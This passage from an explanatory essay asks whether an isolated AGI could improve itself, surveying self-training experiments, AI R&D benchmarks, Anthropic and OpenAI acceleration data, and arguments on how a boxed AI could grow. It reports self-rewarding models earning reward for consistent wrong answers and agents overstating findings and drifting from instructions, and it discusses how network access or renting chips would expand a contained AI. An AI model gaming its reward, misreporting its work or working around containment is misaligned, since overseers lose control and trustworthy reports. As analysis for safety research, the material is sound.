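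Keeping all the text gives each generation more to process, which fixed hardware cannot support forever. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which each new model trains on a fixed-size sample of all the text accumulated so far. The error rose for a while and then levelled off. A sealed machine can therefore avoid the worst of model collapse without increasing the computation per generation, though none of these methods made later models better than the first. The main difference from Absolute Zero is that these experiments had no evaluator to pick out good text.

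### Self-correction without outside feedback

A model might also improve its answers by reviewing them. Early results from 2023 seemed promising, but some of the experiments used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested self-correction without this help. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% because it changed correct answers to wrong ones.

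These results describe models that nobody had trained to check their work. Later reasoning models learned to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, as evidence that such training can produce self-verification. A model can therefore correct its own answers without help, although it learned the skill from an outside evaluator. A sealed machine could have this skill from the start, and could develop it further with a proof checker.

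How much rereading helps also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues report that unaided correction still helps somewhat when a model checks its answer against explicit requirements, such as a word limit. In a comparison of nine models on literary translation, revision mostly improved fluency and style, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. A reader could therefore mistake a smoother translation for a more accurate one.

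### Models that reward their own errors

Unlike self-correction, which changes a single answer, training a model on its own grades can make an error permanent. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights write several answers to each request, score them and train on the resulting preferences. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, and its judgements agreed more often with human rankings. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the AI judge used to compare them with GPT-4 Turbo's was known to favour long answers, so the true gain is uncertain.

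Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, showed more precisely how self-reward goes wrong. Their model invented short Python programs and predicted what each would print. The reward depended on the true output in some runs, and in others it was the share of the model's 16 answers that agreed with one another. An optional filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice.

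Under every reward tested, including agreement alone, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70% with the filter on and fell below 1% with it off. Without the filter, a model rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer each time, and after about 200 steps it was earning almost the maximum reward with almost no correct answers. Rewarding true outputs did not help either, because the exercises filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run.

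Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a tiny programming language in which every program has one definite output. Without the filter, models rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%. An environment with definite answers can therefore make the filter unnecessary for a model rewarded for correctness, but it does not prevent the decline in a model that rewards itself for consistency.

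Collapse can also begin before ordinary tests reveal it. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test scores held up until the leak was much larger. If a sealed system tracked only its own reward, it would appear to be improving steadily. It could detect the problem by keeping some exercises with reliable answers out of training and testing itself on them.

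### Why the gains level off

These experiments show that improvement inside a box is possible, and that earlier gains can help with later ones. Most of the successful systems had an evaluator the model could not persuade, such as the rules of a game, a Python interpreter or a set of software tests. All of these fit on an equipped sealed machine. R-Zero shows that even on a bare machine, a model can improve somewhat for a few rounds by voting on its own answers.

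None of the experiments shows sustained compounding, let alone unlimited improvement. In most cases with scores for each round, the first round brought most of the gain. A finite run could not demonstrate unlimited improvement anyway, and a test with a maximum score of 100% cannot measure any improvement after a system reaches it.

In every case the designers also kept part of the system fixed. AlphaZero could not redesign its training algorithm, Absolute Zero could not add a new kind of exercise, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not retrain its model. Once a system has improved the parts it can change as far as it can, the fixed parts limit further improvement. Pu and colleagues found such a limit even when training was stable, because the model ran out of new kinds of problem to set itself.

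An AGI might not plateau where these systems did. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and kept improving for longer in R-Zero, and RemoteZero started improving again with more data. An AGI with enough compute could also work on the parts that the designers held fixed, including the training algorithm and the model itself.

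## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

AI agents already work on some of the parts that those experiments held fixed, such as training methods and the code that trains new models. Some of the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers give agents computers and a goal and compare the results with people's work. The rest comes from AI companies that use their own models to build the next ones. The tests show more clearly what the agents contributed, but the company records cover far more work.

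### An automated post-training run

Post-training is the stage in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to reason, follow instructions or use tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, had AI agents run this stage for a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights. People set the goal, a high score in the chip maker NVIDIA's public competition on logic puzzles, and wrote the starting code. The agents then worked without human help for several weeks, in four rounds. Each round went as follows:

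1. Eight agents receive identical copies of the starting code. One keeps it as a baseline, to show how much scores vary by luck, and the other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule.
2. The agents edit the code, launch training runs, fix failures and test the resulting models.
3. A collector agent gathers the results and fetches scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
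4. A "meta agent" rewrites the instructions for the next round, following a set of rules that it can read but not change.

Every round starts again from the original code. Only the instructions carry over, including recommended settings and a list of dead ends.

| Round | Best internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
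| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model came 8th of about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry's 0.87.

In round 3 the agents raised the internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The internal gain came mostly from training the model on equation puzzles, where its accuracy rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

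The discovery depended partly on human guidance. Through the fixed rules, people had already instructed the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores, and the system applied this principle correctly. It also needed the outside score. With only its internal score, it would have kept the round 3 model as its best. The collector used a network connection to get the outside score, but Shi and colleagues do not say whether the other agents could browse the web. They ran the campaign only once, and luck can easily account for a difference of 0.01.

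The agents were also not training themselves. The improved Nemotron model never replaced the models that ran the experiments, so only a set of instructions improved from round to round. The same system has post-trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there are no human results at those sizes for comparison.

### Tests that need new ideas

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. Epoch AI chose the goal. Unrestricted web access would have defeated the test's purpose,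 which depended on the agents not knowing the human method.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, using a virtual machine with access to AI chips and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. People had chosen the questions, but the agents had to design the studies. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online even with internet access.

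The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original researchers gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, failed to abandon unpromising approaches, tracked their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. They also responded without much imagination when a study's design proved flawed. A different model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways. Two questions are a small sample, and the judges had written competing papers on them, but the scores were so low that modest bias would not change the verdict.

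Anthropic reports much better results on tasks with a clear measure of success. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not imply that a real training run would speed up 52-fold.

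Another of Anthropic's tests gave agents an open problem in AI safety, namely how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The test measures how much of the gap is recovered between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The AI agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

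A clear score seems to help, but it can't fully explain the difference in results, because Epoch AI's task had one too. The human standards also differed. Epoch AI compared its agents with a successful method that had already stood out from many people's attempts, while Anthropic compared its agents with two people working for a week. An ordinary researcher with Epoch AI's budget might also have failed to match that method. Agents seem able to outdo capable people at improving a given score by trial and error, but they don't yet seem able to match the best ideas of a whole field.

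Choosing what to try next falls between these kinds of work. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed a poor lead, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time. The models are improving at this, but these were all cases where the researcher was known to have chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

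### AlphaEvolve and Google's training software

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a deployed system for improving programs. Gemini language models write changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar process to change its own scaffold, whereas AlphaEvolve changes other programs. People choose those programs and the evaluators.

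Some of those programs help train Gemini. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the matrix multiplication routines on Google's chips by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres.

This is a recursive loop in the strict sense, because a Gemini model helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, which can run later versions of AlphaEvolve. But the loop is weak, since halving training time would take about 69 successive reductions of 1%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

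Published successes can also give a misleading picture of AI's average contribution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out that developers mostly report AI contributions that worked, and that these are hard to compare with the human effort around them.

### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. This figure counts lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude from its records. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Lines added per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026.

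Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that would not previously have been worth an engineer's time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This held under each of the standard economic models Kwa tried. If coding has a weight of one-third in research and other work can partly replace it, as in the intermediate case of the growth models, eight times as much coding doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The gain is smaller if the new code is wordier or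 less useful than the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because the sample was small and the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. People find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without a tool they use every day.

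Work that AI does not speed up also limits the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With 80% of the work going 8 times as fast, the whole goes 3.3 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not push it past 5 times. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer takes on part of that job, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

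AI-written code that passes automatic tests still needs review. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code and surveys measure what goes into research. To find out whether the models are improving faster, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. METR published the assessment as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

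Their main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They fitted one trend to the company's models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to its models since then, including unreleased ones, and compared the slopes.

| Comparison | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
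| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. At least two things could explain why the estimate based on all developers' models was low. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggest, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

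Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise steady trend. The benchmarks may also be getting too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

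The assessors then guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9. The 80% figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year.

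Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence involved but acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

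Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

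### Other causes of the acceleration

Anthropic may simply have adopted a better training method later than its competitors. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and also attributes it to reasoning models.

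This explanation fits the public data well. It would also account for why METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included, since OpenAI's speed-up falls within the earlier period. But METR's assessors, who had seen unpublished internal evidence, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Better training methods and help from AI can also work together. A one-time change of method should leave Anthropic's pace steady at its new level, while growing help from AI should keep raising it.

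More computers for experiments could be another cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for them, and Tadepalli calculates that such purchases would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

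In Tadepalli's account, the company buys the extra computers partly because of AI, so the feedback is real, but some of it depends on the company's budget. A program on fixed hardware would get only the feedback that comes from labour.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's record avoids the problem of benchmarks becoming too easy for newer models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's base models (those before post-training) predict a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower values mean better prediction.

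Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. The three researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased model. The best-fitting breakpoint was February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

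The ratio of 7 is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from post-training, which this measure leaves out. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's own loss curve in reply, lists the same omission among the measure's drawbacks (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

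The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and Toby Ord, whose work on growth models appears above, suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the loss per token even if the model predicts no better. But that change came well before 2026, so it would not explain the break.

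Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, offers an explanation that METR left out. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research that came together at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used computing power that had previously been unusable. This would fit both the timing of the break and the flat period before it. gw considers it the leading explanation, though not a certain one.

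The broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its base models improved unusually fast in 2026, but it does not show who or what found the improvements.

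### Forecasts

Forecasters who accept that AI is speeding up AI research still disagree about what will follow. Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment of Anthropic. In November 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

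Other forecasts from the same year are slower. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027, which would be a smaller gain than the previous year's.

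Several forecasters now expect faster progress than they did before. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Mowshowitz, who thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people. This shift is some evidence that the earlier forecasts were too low, but the forecasters' agreement adds little because they were reacting to the same few measurements.

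In support of fast progress, Anthropic argues that most advances in AI research come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that its models now excel at this. Even if people still chose every research direction, each could steer much more work. The company also expects that judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then learn.

The case for slower progress draws on the failures in Epoch AI's test and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. If good research ideas limit progress, speeding up everything else will help less and less, as Amdahl's law implies. Anthropic accepts that its curves might flatten, that judgement might not come from more data and compute, and that chips or electricity might run short, but it considers a stall unlikely. It thinks the most likely course is continued gains with people still setting the direction.

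Much of the disagreement is about whether the pace will keep rising or has risen only once. If the pace doubles and then holds steady, two years bring as much progress as four years at the old pace. If it doubles again after the first year, they bring as much as six. One year of data from one company, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9, is not enough to tell which is happening.

### What is improving itself

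The records show recursion, in that earlier gains in AI are helping to produce later ones. Claude writes most of the code Anthropic uses to build later versions of Claude, and AlphaEvolve shortened the training of the models it runs on. This is true even if AI accounts for much less than 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. The records do not establish that these gains keep compounding, because compute, staff and training methods all changed during the same period, and nobody has shown that AI's contribution alone would offset the rising difficulty of research.

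These records show a whole company improving. At Anthropic, people choose the goals, judge the results and review the code. Its models run on chips that other companies make, and its researchers read what other laboratories publish. A single program that had to replace all of this might progress more slowly or stop. It might also manage without some of it. The records don't show which parts are essential, because no company has tried to build a leading model without them.

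Data may be one of the hardest parts to replace. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest of these models used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the balance may differ at full scale. The newer collections were better partly because people had gathered more of the web and partly because they had found better ways to extract and filter text. A program could also improve extraction and filtering using text it already has.

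## What isolation removes and what network access adds

A boxed AGI would lack some of the outside inputs that AI companies rely on, and which ones it lacked would depend on the box.

| Input | Bare sealed machine | Equipped sealed machine | Supplied data centre | Networked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What it holds at the start | The same, plus output from simulators | New deliveries | Anything public, as soon as it appears |
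| Compute | Fixed | Fixed | Grows when operators add chips | Grows with what it can pay for |
| Tests against the world | Only of its own hardware | Only of its own hardware | Experiments that operators run | Users, online services and laboratories for hire |
| Help | Copies of itself | Copies of itself and software tools | Operators | People and other AI systems anywhere |
| What it waits for | Its own computing | Its own computing | Operators and deliveries | Replies, shipments and outside experiments |

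The operators of a supplied data centre could in principle fetch anything listed in the last column, so the biggest difference is between the two sealed machines and the other two settings.

### What a boxed AI keeps

Turchin considered which kinds of improvement a boxed AI could still make before it became superintelligent. It could not upgrade its hardware. It could learn and form new ideas, but it would have trouble reading the whole internet, running a very large simulation or running many copies of itself. Rewriting its code might also be difficult if the machine kept code physically separate from working memory, though most computers do not.

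Turchin thinks such an AI would do better to improve its rules for thinking, as Eurisko did when it wrote rules about its own rules. For example, an AI might learn which kinds of experiment to try first. Such a rule needs less testing than new core code and is less likely to crash the system. Turchin estimates that learning and better rules could make a boxed AI 10 to 1,000 times more intelligent, where "10 times" means roughly that it would win a fixed game ten times for every loss.

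Turchin also gives a multiplier for many kinds of improvement at different stages of an AI's development. He calls all the figures in this table "guestimates", and a dash means he gives no figure for that stage.

| Kind of improvement | Boxed AI | AI on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passive learning, such as training on stored data | Millions | – |
| Learning important new facts | Thousands | – |
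| More copies of the AI | 1,000 | – |
| More hardware | – | 1,000 to millions |
| Specialised chips | – | 100 |
| Faster processors | – | 3 |
| Experiments and simulations | – | Millions |
| Rewriting its core code | – | 100 |

Turchin's guesses are not very consistent. Those in the boxed column multiply to at least a trillion, far above the 1,000 Turchin gives as the upper limit for a boxed AI. The figure for copies also conflicts with Turchin's remark that a boxed AI would find copying difficult. On fixed hardware that is already busy, ten copies would each run at a tenth of the speed, so copying helps only if the machine has spare computing power.

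Turchin's method of combining the gains is more useful than the figures. If about 30 kinds of improvement each double performance once, and the gains multiply, performance rises by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. If a box ruled out ten of the 30, the factor would still be 2²⁰, or about a million. On this model, isolation greatly lowers the final level of performance but doesn't prevent improvement. But Turchin's evidence that gains multiply comes from one study of a search method for game-playing programs, in which more processor cores and faster cores multiplied each other's effects. Thirty different kinds of improvement would probably overlap, since a better memory and a better search method may fix some of the same mistakes.

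### Growing alone or trading

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in *Engineering Utopia* (2008) that a new AI of roughly human ability would do badly on its own. To improve every part of itself, it would have to become expert in chip design, software, power supply and many other fields, and keep up with the rest of the world in all of them. Hall thought it should specialise in whatever it did best, sell that work and buy everything else, because products on the market keep improving without its help.

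The economist Robin Hanson made a broader argument later that year, in a long debate with Yudkowsky. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory outgrew everyone else, because ideas spread and each depended on goods that others made. Hanson expects the same of AI. He thinks a capable mind consists mostly of a vast number of specific pieces of knowledge, and that no one project can produce more than a small share of them. He suggested that no one should invest in a company that claimed its tools were so good at making better tools that it would soon take over much of the economy, and he saw little reason to think differently about a project to build a self-improving AI.

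Yudkowsky replied that people overtook chimpanzees because human brains changed, not because the two species traded. People soon had abilities that no amount of cooperation among chimpanzees would have produced. Yudkowsky also doubted that early AI systems could trade improvements, because a part made for one design might not work in another. This second reply looks weaker now because developers of neural networks routinely adopt each other's training methods, and any language model can learn from text that another has written.

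How much trade matters depends on how much research the AGI does compared with the outside world. Suppose an AGI does as much research as 1,000 people, and a network connection would let it use the results of a million researchers elsewhere. The connection then gives it about 1,000 times as much research to draw on as it produces alone. If it does the work of 100 million people, the same connection adds only 1%. Hall and Hanson therefore have a strong case about a system that has just reached human level, and Yudkowsky has one about a system that has grown far beyond it. An isolated AGI might never get from the first stage to the second, because doing that much research takes a great many chips.

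Even if Hall and Hanson are right, their conclusion is about relative speed. A sealed machine that improves by 5% a year in a world that improves by 50% falls behind, but its gains may still compound. Falling behind matters to an investor or a rival, but it has less bearing on whether the machine can improve itself at all.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a more fundamental objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular surroundings and that a brain alone has little of it. A child who grows up without other people does not learn to speak or count, however good the child's brain is. On this view, most of what we call human intelligence is in language, books, tools and institutions. A better brain would gain little without these, so an AI could not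 become vastly more intelligent by redesigning only its own "brain".

Yudkowsky answered in the same year that surroundings can be necessary without being the only thing that matters. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn mathematics. Since their surroundings were the same as a human child's, the brain must account for the difference. Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. It learned Go from the rules alone, without the culture that people had built up around the game over thousands of years. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

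Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky because its rules completely describe the environment in which a player has to do well. Unlike medicine, all of Go can fit inside a sealed machine. But Chollet's comparison with an isolated child has become less apt as an argument about AGI. A model trained on trillions of words has already absorbed much of the language and recorded knowledge that the child lacks. It keeps these when disconnected from the network, but loses access to whatever people write and discover afterwards.

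### Stored content and spare hardware

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways an AI might suddenly become more capable. He distinguished a system's basic design from its content, meaning its stored knowledge and specialised skills. An AI might reach human level before it had read centuries of scientific work. It could then become much more capable by reading this work, even if nobody could improve its design. Bostrom also noted that when somebody first writes software of human ability, the world may already have enough computers to run a huge number of copies, or to run one much faster.

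An AI could read far more quickly than a person. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 600,000 years to get through the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data, while training runs last weeks or months. But much of Bostrom's first gain has already happened, because developers now give their models most of the useful public text before those models reach human level. An AGI built this way would start with that content even in a box, and the internet would add mainly newer, private or specialised material. Without a connection, it could still learn more from text it had read once but not fully understood.

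The second gain depends on how much hardware the AGI needs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. The largest data centres held about 300,000. If it could rent every AI chip on Earth, an AGI that filled one of these data centres could in theory expand its hardware only about 50-fold, while one that ran on a single eight-chip server could expand almost two million-fold. Nobody could rent more than a fraction of the total, but an AGI that needs little hardware still has far more to gain from a connection.

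### Agents with and without the internet

Bostrom, Hall and Hanson had no AI agents to test. Some recent benchmarks allow a direct comparison, at least for looking things up.

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks include parts of AI development, such as training a small language model to solve chess puzzles and speeding up the code that a model runs on its chips. Five models attempted every task eight times with web search and eight times without. Search raised the average score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% range from −0.011 to 0.018, so the benefit was probably under 0.02 and may have been zero.

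The agents had used search in only 13% of the runs that allowed it, so Cole and colleagues told two of the models to study earlier work before writing any code. The agents then searched in 79 of 80 runs, but on average scored the same as agents given the same instruction without web access. A review of the runs suggests this was because the models could come up with most of the ideas without search. Of the 180 ideas from the web that agents used in their final work, the same models had come up with 132 in runs without search. The rest of the benefit came mostly from small technical details. One agent that had already planned a faster routine for an Nvidia chip looked up the exact form of an instruction and had working code nine minutes later.

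Extra time helped much more than search, and a sealed machine may have plenty of time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher on a 100-point scale with the full time limit than with half of it.

The comparison has limits. Cole and colleagues accepted only tasks that would still need a lot of engineering after an agent had adapted the best public work, which reduces what search could contribute. Their search tool also read a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026, and agents could not download software or data. An equipped sealed machine could hold such a copy. One monthly release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains two or three billion pages, and their compressed plain text takes up roughly 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The experiment therefore compares sealed machines with and without a stored copy of the web.

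*DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents update software documentation, points to the same conclusion. Its agents had no internet access, and a review covered 683 runs on tasks that no agent had solved. Agents tried to reach the network in 73 of these runs, usually to install or check something, and in only 10 to find outside evidence that a correct answer required. Agents in other runs may have needed such evidence without realising it, so 10 is a minimum.

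In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents had to design methods for machine-learning tasks, which is closer to self-improvement. Five of the systems had unrestricted internet access, but they searched for material on the task in only 2 of their 60 set-ups. In a separate comparison, the experimenters gave the agents a collection of relevant human work. Results improved in 20 cases, got worse in 15 and stayed the same in one. This is weak evidence that human work is of no use, because the agents opened only 5.4% of the collection and may have used it poorly.

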